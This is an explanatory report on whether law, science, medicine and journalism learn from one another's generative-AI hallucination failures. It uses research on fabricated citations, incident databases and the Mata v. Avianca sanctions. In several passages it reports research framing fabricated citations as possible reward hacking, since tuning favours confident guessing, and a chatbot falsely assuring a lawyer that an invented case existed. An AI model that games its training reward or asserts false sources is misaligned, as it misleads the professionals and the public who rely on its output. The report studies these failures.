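# Do Professions Learn from Each Other's Generative AI Failures?

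## What would count as one profession learning from another's AI failure?

Generative AI is software, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, that produces new text or images from patterns in its training data. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, lawyers, researchers, journalists, doctors, consultants and officials all began using such tools within a few years of each other. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a paper on errors in medical AI, reports that two-thirds of US physicians used AI for clinical tasks in 2024, up from 38% the year before. All these tools sometimes present false content as fact, an error called hallucination. Its best-known form is the fabricated citation, a reference to a court case, article or book that does not exist.

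One early and very public AI failure came from law. In June 2023, a New York judge fined the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) says he guessed at the time that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers and other professionals against making similar mistakes", and now calls the guess naive. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions about such filings, held 116 cases when Willison wrote in May 2025 and 1,455 a year later.

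Willison guessed that lawyers would learn from other lawyers' failures, and that everybody else would learn from them too. This section is about the second guess. A failure harms the profession where it happens, but others can study it with little effort and almost no harm to themselves. If lessons cross over, one law firm's embarrassment can make hospitals and newsrooms more cautious. Otherwise, each profession has to learn the same lesson from its own failures, including professions where false material can influence a treatment or a public budget. Researchers who study organisations call learning from the experience of others vicarious learning. Here, a lesson transfers when a failure in one profession causes a change in another. Much of what looks like transfer may not meet this demanding definition.

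### How a model comes to invent a reference

A language model, the program inside a chatbot, learns which words tend to follow which by training on an enormous amount of text. It can't look things up unless its developer connects it to a search tool. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces invented facts to two steps in training.

In the initial step, the model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model will then make false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. Sorting is easy where there is a pattern, as with spelling, and close to hopeless where there is none, as with a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong, even if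 every sentence it learned from was true. Most parts of a reference, such as the third author, the volume and the page, are more like birthdays than spelling.

Developers then train the model further and grade it on tests, most of which give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, so tuning for high scores favours guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title.

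Made-up citations look convincing because their parts are real. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method that marketers use to rank customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. One result was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", dated 2010, with four authors, a volume and page numbers. This paper does not exist, but the journal does, two of the surnames belong to researchers who have published together, and the title resembles that of a real article. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes the same pattern across four models, with citations whose fields each pass on their own but together match no real paper.

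The problem is worse for obscure work. Niimi checked 100 references from GPT-4.1 and found that it reproduced papers with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word, but garbled or invented little-cited ones. That is a small sample from one model in one discipline, but a study in another field points the same way. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had GPT-4o write six short literature reviews on mental disorders. It invented 35 of the 176 references, including 4 of 68 on major depression and 14 of 48 on body dysmorphic disorder, which far fewer people study. It gave 33 of the invented references a DOI, the permanent code that leads to an article's web page. Twelve of those DOIs didn't work. The other 21 led to real but unrelated articles, so a reader who checked only that a journal page loaded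 would have been reassured.

Newer models fabricate fewer references, but still many. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to fill in a missing reference in 69 biomedical passages. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of the answers were fabricated, compared with 35.3% across the five released in 2026. The test was hard because 50 of the passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so there was no true original to recover. The lowest rate was 10.2%, from Claude Opus 4.8, which declined about half the requests. Web search does not eliminate the problem. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by ten search-equipped systems had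 probably never existed.

### Three kinds of false material

Fabricated citations are the easiest AI failures to check because, as Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, "A cited reference exists or it does not." A clerk with a database can settle most cases in a minute, and software can settle many. When Rao and colleagues let models run a simple link checker on their own answers, the share of broken web addresses fell below 1%.

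A false quotation attributes words to a real person or document that never said or contained them. Checking one means searching the source's full text or, if the words supposedly came from an interview, consulting a recording or asking the speaker. The OECD's *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, concerns *The Future of Truth* by Steven Rosenbaum, who acknowledged that the book contained quotations invented by ChatGPT and Claude. Looking up only the names in the book would not have exposed the false quotations, because the people were real.

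The hardest kind to check is the misrepresented source, a real work cited for something it does not say, because the checker has to read the work and judge. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Are Citations Wrong?*, sorted such errors into nine types and tested eight language models on 1,453 examples. The models did worst on errors that require understanding, such as when a citing author applies a finding about Twitter to all social media. Even two researchers with the relevant passage in front of them agreed only moderately well on the type of error (0.63 and 0.76 on two samples, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

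Authors were also misrepresenting sources long before chatbots. Liu and colleagues cite a 2015 review of medical journals which estimated that about a quarter of quotations misstated their source to some degree. So a misrepresented source in a 2026 article might come from a model or from a careless author, and readers can't tell which from the text. An invented article with an invented DOI is much stronger evidence that a model was used.

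Some cases fall between the categories. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, only about half of the references that led to a real paper listed its authors correctly; most of the others had the real first author but invented co-authors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which re-examined the reference lists of survey papers on AI, argues that tools should check separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim, and should distinguish "not found" from "not checked". The first distinction matters when judging whether a profession has learned, because one that buys a reference checker could eliminate fabricated citations and have fewer scandals while still misrepresenting sources as before.

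### Four stages of learning

"Learning" covers several things that a profession can do separately:

1. Awareness: its members know that the tools invent material.
2. A rule: a court, journal, employer or professional body tells them to check.
3. Verification in practice: they do check AI output against the original source before using it.
4. Fewer errors: less false material reaches the people who rely on the work.

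Awareness was missing at the start. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early sanctions cases repeatedly told judges they had not known a chatbot could make things up, and that some had taken it for a legal database. Rules are the easiest stage to document because they are written down. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) records that in May 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began to require filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers both the existence check and the support check.

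Awareness of a failure and a rule against it don't guarantee a change in practice. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs contained many invented cases. By then courts had been punishing such filings for almost three years, and the duty to cite honestly is far older. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that this lawyer learned that one filing contained a made-up precedent, promised it would not happen again, and then cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. He is only one lawyer, but he knew about the problem, was bound by the rule and had been personally warned, and he still did not look up the cases.

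The stages need not come in order. A careful newsroom may check everything without a written rule, and errors can become less common because the software improved, even if nobody learned anything.

### Three tests of transfer

Suppose a medical journal starts running every reference through a checker, and its editors say they have learned from the lawyers. For the editors to be right, three things would have to be true.

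The change must have come before the journal's field had its own prominent incident. Otherwise the simpler explanation is that the field learned from its own failure. Whether a field had a real chance to learn from others depends on its lead time, the interval between the first clear public warning it could have used and its own first prominent incident. Two years is enough, but it would be unfair to say that a field with only two weeks failed to learn.

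The lawyers' failure must also have caused the change. Good evidence would be minutes, an editorial or a policy that names the legal cases as the reason, especially if the editors wrote it when they made the decision. A mention alone is weak evidence, since people who had already decided to act could cite *Mata v. Avianca* as a convenient example.

Finally, errors must have fallen below what they would otherwise have been, which is the most difficult of the three to establish. Put roughly, the number of false references that a profession lets out is

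N × a × f × (1 − v)

where N is the number of documents it produces, a is the share that people draft with AI, f is the average number of false references in such a draft, and v is the share of those that someone catches. Checking acts on v. If AI use triples while checkers halve the share of false references that slip through, the total still rises by half, and a profession that has learned something will look as if it has learned nothing.

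It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and see learning where there was none. *Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, an early test on health research, found that 159 of 162 articles cited by GPT-3.5 were fake, compared with 53 of 257 for GPT-4. A profession whose members merely switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would have eliminated most of its false references without learning anything.

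Zhao and colleagues offer a partial model for the missing comparison. They looked up 111 million references from scientific papers in large indexes. Some references had always failed to match because of typos or gaps in the indexes, so they used the failure rate from before chatbots spread as a baseline and counted only the excess. That baseline estimates how many errors there would be without AI, whereas a test of transfer needs to estimate how many there would be with the same AI but without the other profession's lesson. This would require comparing similar groups, such as two sets of journals with equal AI use, only one of which reacted to the legal cases.

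### The same tools and the same news

When professions have similar AI failures or responses, the main alternative explanation to learning from each other is a common cause. They all received the same tools, which fail in much the same way everywhere. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, scientific literature and medicine to a dozen freely downloadable models. Some were raw models that had only been through initial training, and others had been further tuned to act as assistants. Asking for citations raised the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the tuned models than in the raw ones, and the pattern held in all three domains. Naboulsi leaves open whether the tuning rewards answers that merely look well sourced or the models are simply following instructions. The models were also smaller than the leading commercial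 ones. The consistency across domains matters more here than the reason for the increase, because a doctor, a lawyer and a chemist who each ask for sources can run into the same trouble independently.

Professions also hear the same general warnings. Zhao and colleagues note that developers advise all their users to verify output. Some fields also produced their own evidence early. For example, the test in which nearly all of GPT-3.5's references were fake concerned health research, so a medical journal editor could learn about the problem without hearing of a lawyer's disgrace. If a hospital and a law firm tighten their policies in the same year, each may have reacted to its own experience with AI.

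This objection is weaker for news than for tools, because only some news is a common cause. General coverage of unreliable chatbots is a common cause because it reaches every profession alike. But when coverage of a fined lawyer frightens a newspaper editor, the news is a channel of transfer between professions, since there would have been no story without the lawyer's failure.

The two accounts predict different things. If a common cause drives the changes, each profession should change at a pace set by its own adoption of the tools, whether or not another profession has recently had a failure. If professions learn from each other, changes should cluster after the other profession's failure and copy unusual details of its remedies, such as a signed statement that every authority exists. People in close contact with the profession that had the failure, like lawyers who work in hospitals and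 newspapers, should also act sooner than their colleagues. Both accounts could be partly true, and the task would then be to estimate how much sooner a profession acted than it would have otherwise.

### Who checks and who punishes

Professions differ in how likely anyone is to notice an error. In court, an opponent has a strong reason to look up the other side's cases, the judge may too, and the result goes on the public record. Penalties in Charlotin's list range from a warning to a fine or a public censure. In science, moderators, referees and editors do the checking, mostly unpaid or in a hurry, and they seldom open every reference. Among preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced into journals, 85.3% of the apparently invented references survived to publication. The usual penalty is a correction or a retraction, the formal withdrawal of a paper, and it can take years. Newspapers rely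 on editors before publication and readers after it, and some have fired the journalist. A clinician who asks a chatbot a question at work is often the only person who sees the answer. If it is wrong, any harm falls on the patient, perhaps without either of them finding out why.

This affects what there is to learn. A doctor can learn from a lawyer's fine that chatbots invent sources, but can't conclude that anyone will check the doctor's own sources, because often nobody will. This also distorts the evidence. Even in law, UNC Law Library warns, "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught". A profession with few checkers and few public penalties will have few known incidents, whether or not it has learned anything.

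## What can incident counts show about learning?

Two public collections gather AI failures from every field. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, while the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor largely with software. If professions were learning from each other's failures, false material should become rarer, but the totals in these collections may not show this. A total can rise while people become more careful and fall while they become less careful, partly because of how cases get into a collection.

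### The AI Incident Database

The machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database to stop companies from repeating each other's mistakes. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) took commercial aviation as a model. After a crash or near crash, investigators work out what happened and file the results where the whole industry can search them. McGregor partly credits this practice for the 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He argued that once people in AI have a similar list, "it becomes impossible to proceed in ignorance of harms".

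McGregor's intended users were product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation, for example, could search for "translate" and find the case of a user whom police arrested after software turned "good morning" into "attack them". The paper's list did not include professionals who merely use a chatbot at work, such as lawyers and doctors.

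A small non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs the database, with McGregor as executive director and Daniel Atherton as lead editor. Anyone can submit a link to a public account of a failure, such as a news story or a court filing, and an editor decides whether it qualifies. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to ask whether there was a specific event, whether an identifiable AI system helped to cause it, whether it did harm or nearly did, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. Each record has a number, a date, a title, a description of about 500 characters, and fields for who built the system, who used it, whom it harmed and what kind of system it was. All reports about the same event share one number.

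An invented citation qualifies once it enters what the guide calls a "consequential legal workflow", such as a court filing. A private draft that somebody corrects before use normally doesn't qualify. This is reasonable for a record of harm, but it means the database contains only failures of verification. If a law firm catches false citations before using them, the database doesn't record them, so other firms can't use it to learn how they were caught.

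*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) drew on all 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of January 2025. By mid-November 2026, the database's numbering had reached 1828, though the true total is probably a little lower because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

### The OECD's monitor

The OECD's monitor takes its cases from the news. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news-tracking service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents (where an AI system led to actual harm), hazards (where it plausibly could) and unrelated stories. A model also uses three articles from different outlets to write each record's title and summary and fill in the type and severity of harm,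 who was affected and the country. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles.

The OECD monitor listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards (OECD) when its newest entry was dated 10 November 2026 and about 19,565 (OECD) when its newest was dated 2 December, a rise of nearly 30 a day. It is more than ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, but much of the gap comes from the rules for what to include. In September, for example, the OECD monitor listed a warning by China's spy chief about AI threats to national security, which was not a system failure. The two collections also overlap. Both include Steven Rosenbaum's book with its invented quotations, so adding the totals would count it twice.

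### Do professionals consult them?

Before the AI Incident Database opened, McGregor reported requests to collaborate from "Big 4" accounting firms, consultancies and law firms, without naming them. The requests show interest, but not that the firms used the database. The database now has an entry on KPMG, one of the Big Four, over a report that allegedly contained invented citations (Incident 1563). In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) later listed central banks, corporations, consultants and researchers among those who rely on the data. But McGregor was appealing for money, and people can rely on a dataset for research without changing how their office checks its work.

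Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026) give the most concrete account in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*. Trustible, a company that sells software for overseeing AI and sponsors the database, has a language model write a short statement of what the AI system in each incident was meant to do. It does the same for each use of AI that a client has registered, then matches statements with similar meanings. A client can see past failures of tools like its own, including tools from other vendors. The paper doesn't describe a client that changed anything after seeing a match.

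Matching incidents to tools by purpose may also hinder learning between professions. A hospital that registers a tool for summarising medical research will probably see failures of other research tools. It may never see the lawyers' cases, although the same mechanism produces invented references in both fields. There is fair evidence that researchers and AI governance specialists use these collections, but very little that a lawyer, doctor or journalist has changed a habit because of one.

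### How a rising count can hide learning

The formula in the previous section gave the number of false references that a profession lets out. To get from there to a count of incidents takes another factor, the chance that somebody discovers the error and a collection records it. Counting documents instead of references:

recorded incidents = documents × share drafted with AI × chance of a fabrication × chance the author misses it × chance it is discovered and recorded

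The table works through this for an imaginary profession. All the figures are invented.

| | Year one | Year two, if authors check more | Year two, if authors check less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share drafted with AI | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a fabrication | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Chance the author misses it | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of discovery and recording | 1% | 4% | 0.25% |
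| **Recorded incidents** | **50** | **320** | **40** |
| Documents with an uncaught fabrication | 5,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| The same, per AI-drafted document | 10% | 2% | 16% |

In the middle column, the incident count rises 6.4-fold even though the share of AI-drafted documents with an uncaught fabrication falls from 10% to 2%. The count rises because authors draft eight times as many documents with AI and an uncaught error is four times as likely to reach the database. Not all of the improvement is learning, since the software itself may have halved the chance of a fabrication. Authors contributed by catching more fabrications, missing 20% instead of 50%. Readers are still worse off, because 8,000 faulty documents are in circulation instead of 5,000.

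The last column shows the reverse. The count falls by a fifth, which looks like progress, but only because a smaller share of errors comes to light. Authors are checking less, and more than three times as many faulty documents get out. This could easily happen, since a reporter who covered the first fake citation may not cover the hundredth, and database editors may fall behind.

Learning can raise the incident count. A judge who has heard that chatbots invent cases starts looking up cited cases, and so finds fabrications that would have gone unnoticed a year earlier. If authors let fewer errors through while readers catch a larger share of the rest, the count could rise, fall or stay flat.

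Counts still have some use if other facts are available. Suppose an analyst knows only that the count rose from 50 to 320 and that, according to surveys, AI drafting rose eightfold. Had nothing else changed, the count would have reached 400, so the other factors combined must have reduced it by a fifth. If errors were also no less likely to come to light than before, uncaught fabrications per AI-drafted document must have fallen by at least a fifth. The true fall in this example is 80%, so the estimate is cautious but correctly shows a fall. For most real professions, the surveys are the weak part of this method. For example, the finding that two-thirds of US physicians use AI for clinical tasks covers much besides drafting, and it counts users, not documents.

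People read the totals as trends. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, which introduces a tool for classifying cases from the AI Incident Database, starts from the premise that incidents "are on the rise". The OECD notes beside its chart that incidents have gone down as a share of all AI news. Neither figure is a failure rate. The volume of AI news depends on product launches, investments and elections as well as on how much people use the tools, so the share can fall even if nobody has become more careful. Aviation could show an 81-fold improvement only because it had a count of passenger miles. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to present their counts as comparative safety rates without a measure of exposure.

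### Some errors are much easier to see than others

Suppose, again with invented figures, that lawyers and hospital doctors each let 5,000 fabrications through in a year. If a collection records 4% of the lawyers' fabrications and 0.01% of the doctors', it will show 200 legal incidents a year and one medical incident every two years. Nobody has measured the real percentages. Atherton and McGregor say only that harms inside private organisations or in ordinary administration may be underrepresented. The comparison between fields therefore has to be based on who can see each kind of document and has a reason to check it.

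AI failures are most exposed in court filings, where a sanction usually leaves a public decision. Yearly case counts within one country are therefore a fair guide to how many fabrications courts catch. They are a much poorer guide to how many fabrications lawyers file, because judges and opponents now look harder for them than they did in 2023. Comparisons between countries are weaker still, since courts differ in how many decisions they publish.

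Researchers can study scientific papers without relying on reported incidents, because reference lists are public and software can read them. Zhao and colleagues took this approach. For fabricated citations, it largely removes the last factor in the formula, so a trend in such a sample is far more trustworthy than a trend in retractions. The method reveals little about misrepresented sources.

News stories are just as public, but their sources often aren't. If a reporter's chatbot invents a quotation, the person best placed to notice is the supposed speaker, who may never see the article. An outlet that publishes corrections will also look worse in any list of incidents than one that quietly edits the page. A record of newsroom incidents can prove that a particular outlet failed, but it can't be used to rank outlets or to show that newspapers are more careless than law firms.

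Patients' notes are confidential, so a lack of recorded incidents is compatible with almost any error rate. A case can become public when a hospital announces it. Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, for example, told patients that a radiology study had used some of their data in AI tools without authorisation, and its notice became the source for Incident 1823 in the AI Incident Database. But hospitals seldom announce a false sentence in a patient's file. Comparing incident counts in medicine and law therefore can't show whether doctors have learned from lawyers.

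Internal reports by consultants and officials are similarly hidden until somebody publishes them. The database includes the KPMG report and a white paper from South Africa's Home Affairs department with apparently fictitious references, both of which outsiders could read. Counts in this field reflect how much an organisation publishes as much as how carefully it works.

Recent records fit this picture. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) lists 148 incidents added between May and July 2026, of which 19 concern legal, policy, journalistic and other formal records. Of the first 15 by incident number, nine arose in courts or tribunals and three in publishing or news. The others were the KPMG report, the white paper and a college's name-reading software that skipped graduates at a ceremony. None came from a scientific journal or a patient's file. However, lawyers may have made more mistakes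 than doctors, or Atherton may have spent more time on court decisions during those months.

Specialised lists, such as Charlotin's for court decisions, the records of retracted papers and Press Gazette's tracker of newsroom errors, each cover one field in more depth. Their totals can't be compared with one another either, because errors are more visible in some fields than in others.

### The critics and the editors

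Critics' main complaint about incident databases is their reliance on news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the leading databases draw mainly on news and trade media, and *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) calls them "piecemeal" and asks companies to share data on how people use their systems. The editors largely accept this criticism. Atherton tries to correct for the bias by deliberately searching neglected places. After reports of manipulated videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton worked backwards through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents came from Kosovo. The search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but Atherton points out that it also created a cluster that a careless reader could mistake for a crisis.

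The Kosovo cluster shows how much incident counts depend on a few people's time. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits 902 new incidents to Atherton and 93 to the next named contributor. When one person adds so many of the cases, a change in that person's workload or interests can move the total as much as a change in how often incidents happen.

Company data would help estimate the earlier factors in the formula, such as how many documents people draft with AI, but would rarely show whether a lawyer opened the cited case before filing the brief. McGregor has also called for public statistics, telling Bloomberg Government (*Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*) that without them even the most responsible companies will be blamed for harm by the least responsible one.

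Late entries cause a less obvious bias. Of those 15 legal and formal-record cases, only four had happened in the three months when Atherton added them, and nine dated from 2025 or earlier. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, which is based on the database, includes a warning that figures for past years keep changing. On any chart that counts incidents by the date they happened, the latest year is therefore incomplete and will tend to look better than it was. Readers who hope that professions have recently learned from failures will be inclined to mistake this for evidence that they have.

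Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD. Its software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. A lawyer's false brief, the hearing and the fine may be months apart and could each become an incident, which would inflate the total for law because it punishes its errors in public. In the AI Incident Database, a later fine belongs to the original record, but somebody has to find that record. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that suggests the most likely matches to the editor.

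Incident counts depend partly on how editors group similar failures. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that a popular chatbot with even a small rate of hallucination can affect thousands of people in much the same way. The database classes a repeat of a known incident as a "variant" if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. But lawyers and consultants often don't disclose which tool they used, and then an editor can't establish that the system was the same. Whether ten similar briefs count as ten incidents or as one incident with nine variants is therefore partly a matter of judgement. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that the field had no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, so editors have no outside standard to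 settle the question.

Causes are often missing from the records too. Paeth and colleagues reply that some facts cannot be recovered, for instance because a user's settings or logs no longer exist, and that similar gaps have not stopped incident reporting in aviation. As a partial remedy, they offer a classification of technical causes that marks each finding as known or potential. By 2024 annotators had applied it to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The classification covers failures of the system, and the standard fields don't record what anyone studying professional learning wants to know about the people involved, such as whether the author knew that chatbots invent sources, whether the employer had a rule, and why nobody looked up the reference.

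The database can record responses, which are concrete actions that people took because of an incident, such as new review controls or training requirements. If a hospital rewrote its policy because of a lawyer's fine and publicly said so, the change would seem to qualify. Such an entry would be much better evidence that one profession learned from another than any rise or fall in the total number of incidents.

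Individual records are also good evidence of timing. One well-documented case proves that a field had had an incident by a certain date, and the bias towards publicity matters less when the question is when a field had its first prominent incident. However, the editors date a false court filing from the day it was filed. The record of an Indian tribunal that reportedly relied on invented precedents is dated August 2024, but Atherton added it only in the summer of 2026. Nobody outside the case could learn from the error until someone had noticed and published it, so a researcher measuring lead time should use the date of the first public report.

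## What warnings did each profession have before its first prominent incident?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it warned on its website that the chatbot "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". In a sense, this was every profession's first warning. But it didn't mention invented references, and a busy lawyer or doctor could take it to mean only that the software makes mistakes, as people do. A usable warning gives an example of the failure, so that readers know what to check, and appears where the profession is likely to see it. Some fields had such warnings well before others.

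### The winter of 2022–23

Scientists had a warning within weeks of ChatGPT's release. In December 2022, Blanco-González, Cabezón and colleagues (2022) reported in *The Role of AI in Drug Discovery* that they had ChatGPT draft a review article and found that only 6% of its references were correct. They replaced nearly all the references, rewrote most of the text and called the false references "a huge problem". In January, *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?* (Davis, 2023), a post on a blog for scholarly publishers, reported that ChatGPT had made up a claim about a study that did not exist.

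A week later, on 20 January 2023, the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) issued recommendations on chatbots. *Chatbots, ChatGPT, and Scholarly Manuscripts* (Zielinski, Winker and colleagues, 2023) says that chatbots can't be authors and that human authors are responsible for the accuracy of anything a chatbot contributes, including citations. It cites both the 6% figure and Davis's post, so the editors did record what had worried them, but they were reacting mainly to papers that listed ChatGPT as a co-author. The chemists had also run a deliberate test and caught the errors themselves, and they publish in much the same system as medical researchers, so this was hardly a case of one profession learning from another.

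Journalism had its first prominent failure in the same month, when the magazine Futurism revealed that the technology site CNET had used an AI tool to write short articles about personal finance. The tool was CNET's own, not ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *AI Copy Stands Corrected*. After someone pointed out an error, CNET audited all 77 articles. Roush (2023), in *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI stories*, reports that it corrected 41 of them, and CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires* adds that it paused its use of the tool. Gizmodo counted at least five significant errors in one article on compound interest. For example, the article implied that $10,000 in a savings account at 3% would earn $10,300 in a year, when it would earn $300.

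CNET started its test in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, so it had almost no chance to learn from anyone else. Its failure was a good warning that editors can miss plain errors in fluent AI text, but it gave little warning about invented sources, because the reported errors were mostly wrong sums and wrong facts about bank accounts.

On 19 February, two doctors in Brooklyn published a much more specific warning, *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT* (Alkaissi and McFarlane, 2023). They asked the chatbot how a rare metabolic disorder weakens bones, and two of the three mechanisms in its answer were right. When they asked for references, it gave five, with identification numbers from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. None of the five papers existed, and each number belonged to a real but unrelated paper. For example, the number given for an article on bone metabolism belonged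 to a study of titanium staples in urological surgery. When the doctors asked for more recent references, they got the same list with different years.

Law had its own small warning two days later. Administrative Law Matters' *Chat GPT and Legal Research* (2023), a blog post last updated on 21 February, describes a list of articles on administrative fines that ChatGPT had produced. The blogger found nearly all of them plausible, but a research assistant couldn't locate any. The post calls this a cautionary tale for academics and students who build bibliographies. It doesn't mention lawyers who file briefs, but a lawyer who read it would have known to look out for invented citations.

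### *Mata v. Avianca*

Eight days after that update, two lawyers in New York filed the brief that made the problem famous. Their client, Roberto Mata, was suing the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador. On 13 January 2023, Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the claim because it was filed too late. The Montreal Convention, a treaty on international flights, gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused that period.

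In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), reconstructed what the lawyers did from sworn testimony and the chat history. Steven Schwartz, who had practised for about 30 years, mostly in state courts, did the research. His firm's database had limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and his family, and assumed it was "like a super search engine". He asked it to argue his side, and then for supporting decisions, with requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". The chatbot "complied by making them up", Castel writes. Schwartz worked from its excerpts and never had the full text of any of these decisions.

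Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief under penalty of perjury and filed it on 1 March. LoDuca testified that he had read it for flow and grammar, and he looked up none of the cases. The brief contained fabricated citations, false quotations and real cases that didn't support the points they were cited for.

Anyone who read the invented decisions closely could have spotted that something was wrong. The best known, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, starts as a lawsuit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. One of its three supposed judges sits on a different court, and several of the decisions it cites don't exist either. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

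On 15 March Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. On 11 and 12 April Castel, who couldn't find them either, ordered LoDuca to produce them. LoDuca asked for more time and falsely said that he was on vacation, when in fact Schwartz was. On 25 April LoDuca submitted excerpts that Schwartz had taken from ChatGPT. On 4 May Castel ordered LoDuca to explain why he should not be sanctioned. Schwartz did not admit where the cases had come from until 25 May.

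Schwartz said he had not known that ChatGPT could invent cases. "I just never thought it could be made up", he testified. When he could not find *Varghese*, he assumed it was unpublished or hard to access. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". He gave conflicting accounts of when he asked.

Castel may have accepted that Schwartz was ignorant on 1 March, but not that he still was in late April. By then Schwartz knew that Avianca, the court and he himself had all failed to find cases that should have been easy to find. Castel concluded that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. On 22 June 2023 he imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on them and their firm, and ordered them to send the decision to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake opinion.

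Castel writes that the record "would look quite different" if the lawyers had confessed in March or April. The $5,000 penalty therefore punished them at least as much for standing by the fake cases as for using a chatbot. The lawyers defending Schwartz and the firm also listed three of the fake cases among the authorities in a first version of their own brief, but noticed and corrected the error themselves.

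By 1 March, Schwartz could have read at least four public accounts of the kind of failure that caught him. The medical editors had issued their recommendations 40 days before, and Alkaissi and McFarlane had published ten days before. He evidently saw none of them. He didn't need them to find the problem, because his own failed search for *Varghese* was a more direct warning than anything in a medical journal. Lead time measures whether a profession had the opportunity to know, but it is weak evidence of whether anyone was paying attention.

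Medical researchers had also begun measuring fabricated references before the New York Times made *Mata v. Avianca* widely known on 27 May 2023. *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality*, published that April, set out to count how often ChatGPT invents references in research proposals. In May, *The Readiness of ChatGPT to Write Scientific Case Reports Independently* described falsified DOIs as a problem already reported in other papers, and noted that every chat window now carried a disclaimer about incorrect information. A legal research blog also warned about invented citations that month in *This Citation Does Not Exist*.

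### The first rules

Three days later, on 30 May, Judge Brantley Starr in Texas became the first judge to require lawyers to certify either that no AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against print reporters or a legal database. Starr warned in the order that the software can "make stuff up", Legal Dive reported. Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania followed on 6 June, and Judges Gabriel Fuentes in Illinois and Stephen Vaden at the Court of International Trade on 8 June. A court in Manitoba, Canada, issued its own direction on 23 June, and one in Yukon did so on 26 June. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* (2023), an article in a journal for judges, traces this sequence.

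All four American orders came before Castel had fined anyone, so news of the embarrassment, not the penalty, must have prompted them. The three-day gap suggests that the story triggered, or at least hastened, Starr's order. These judges learned vicariously, acting to prevent in their own courtrooms what had happened in somebody else's, but the lesson stayed within one profession.

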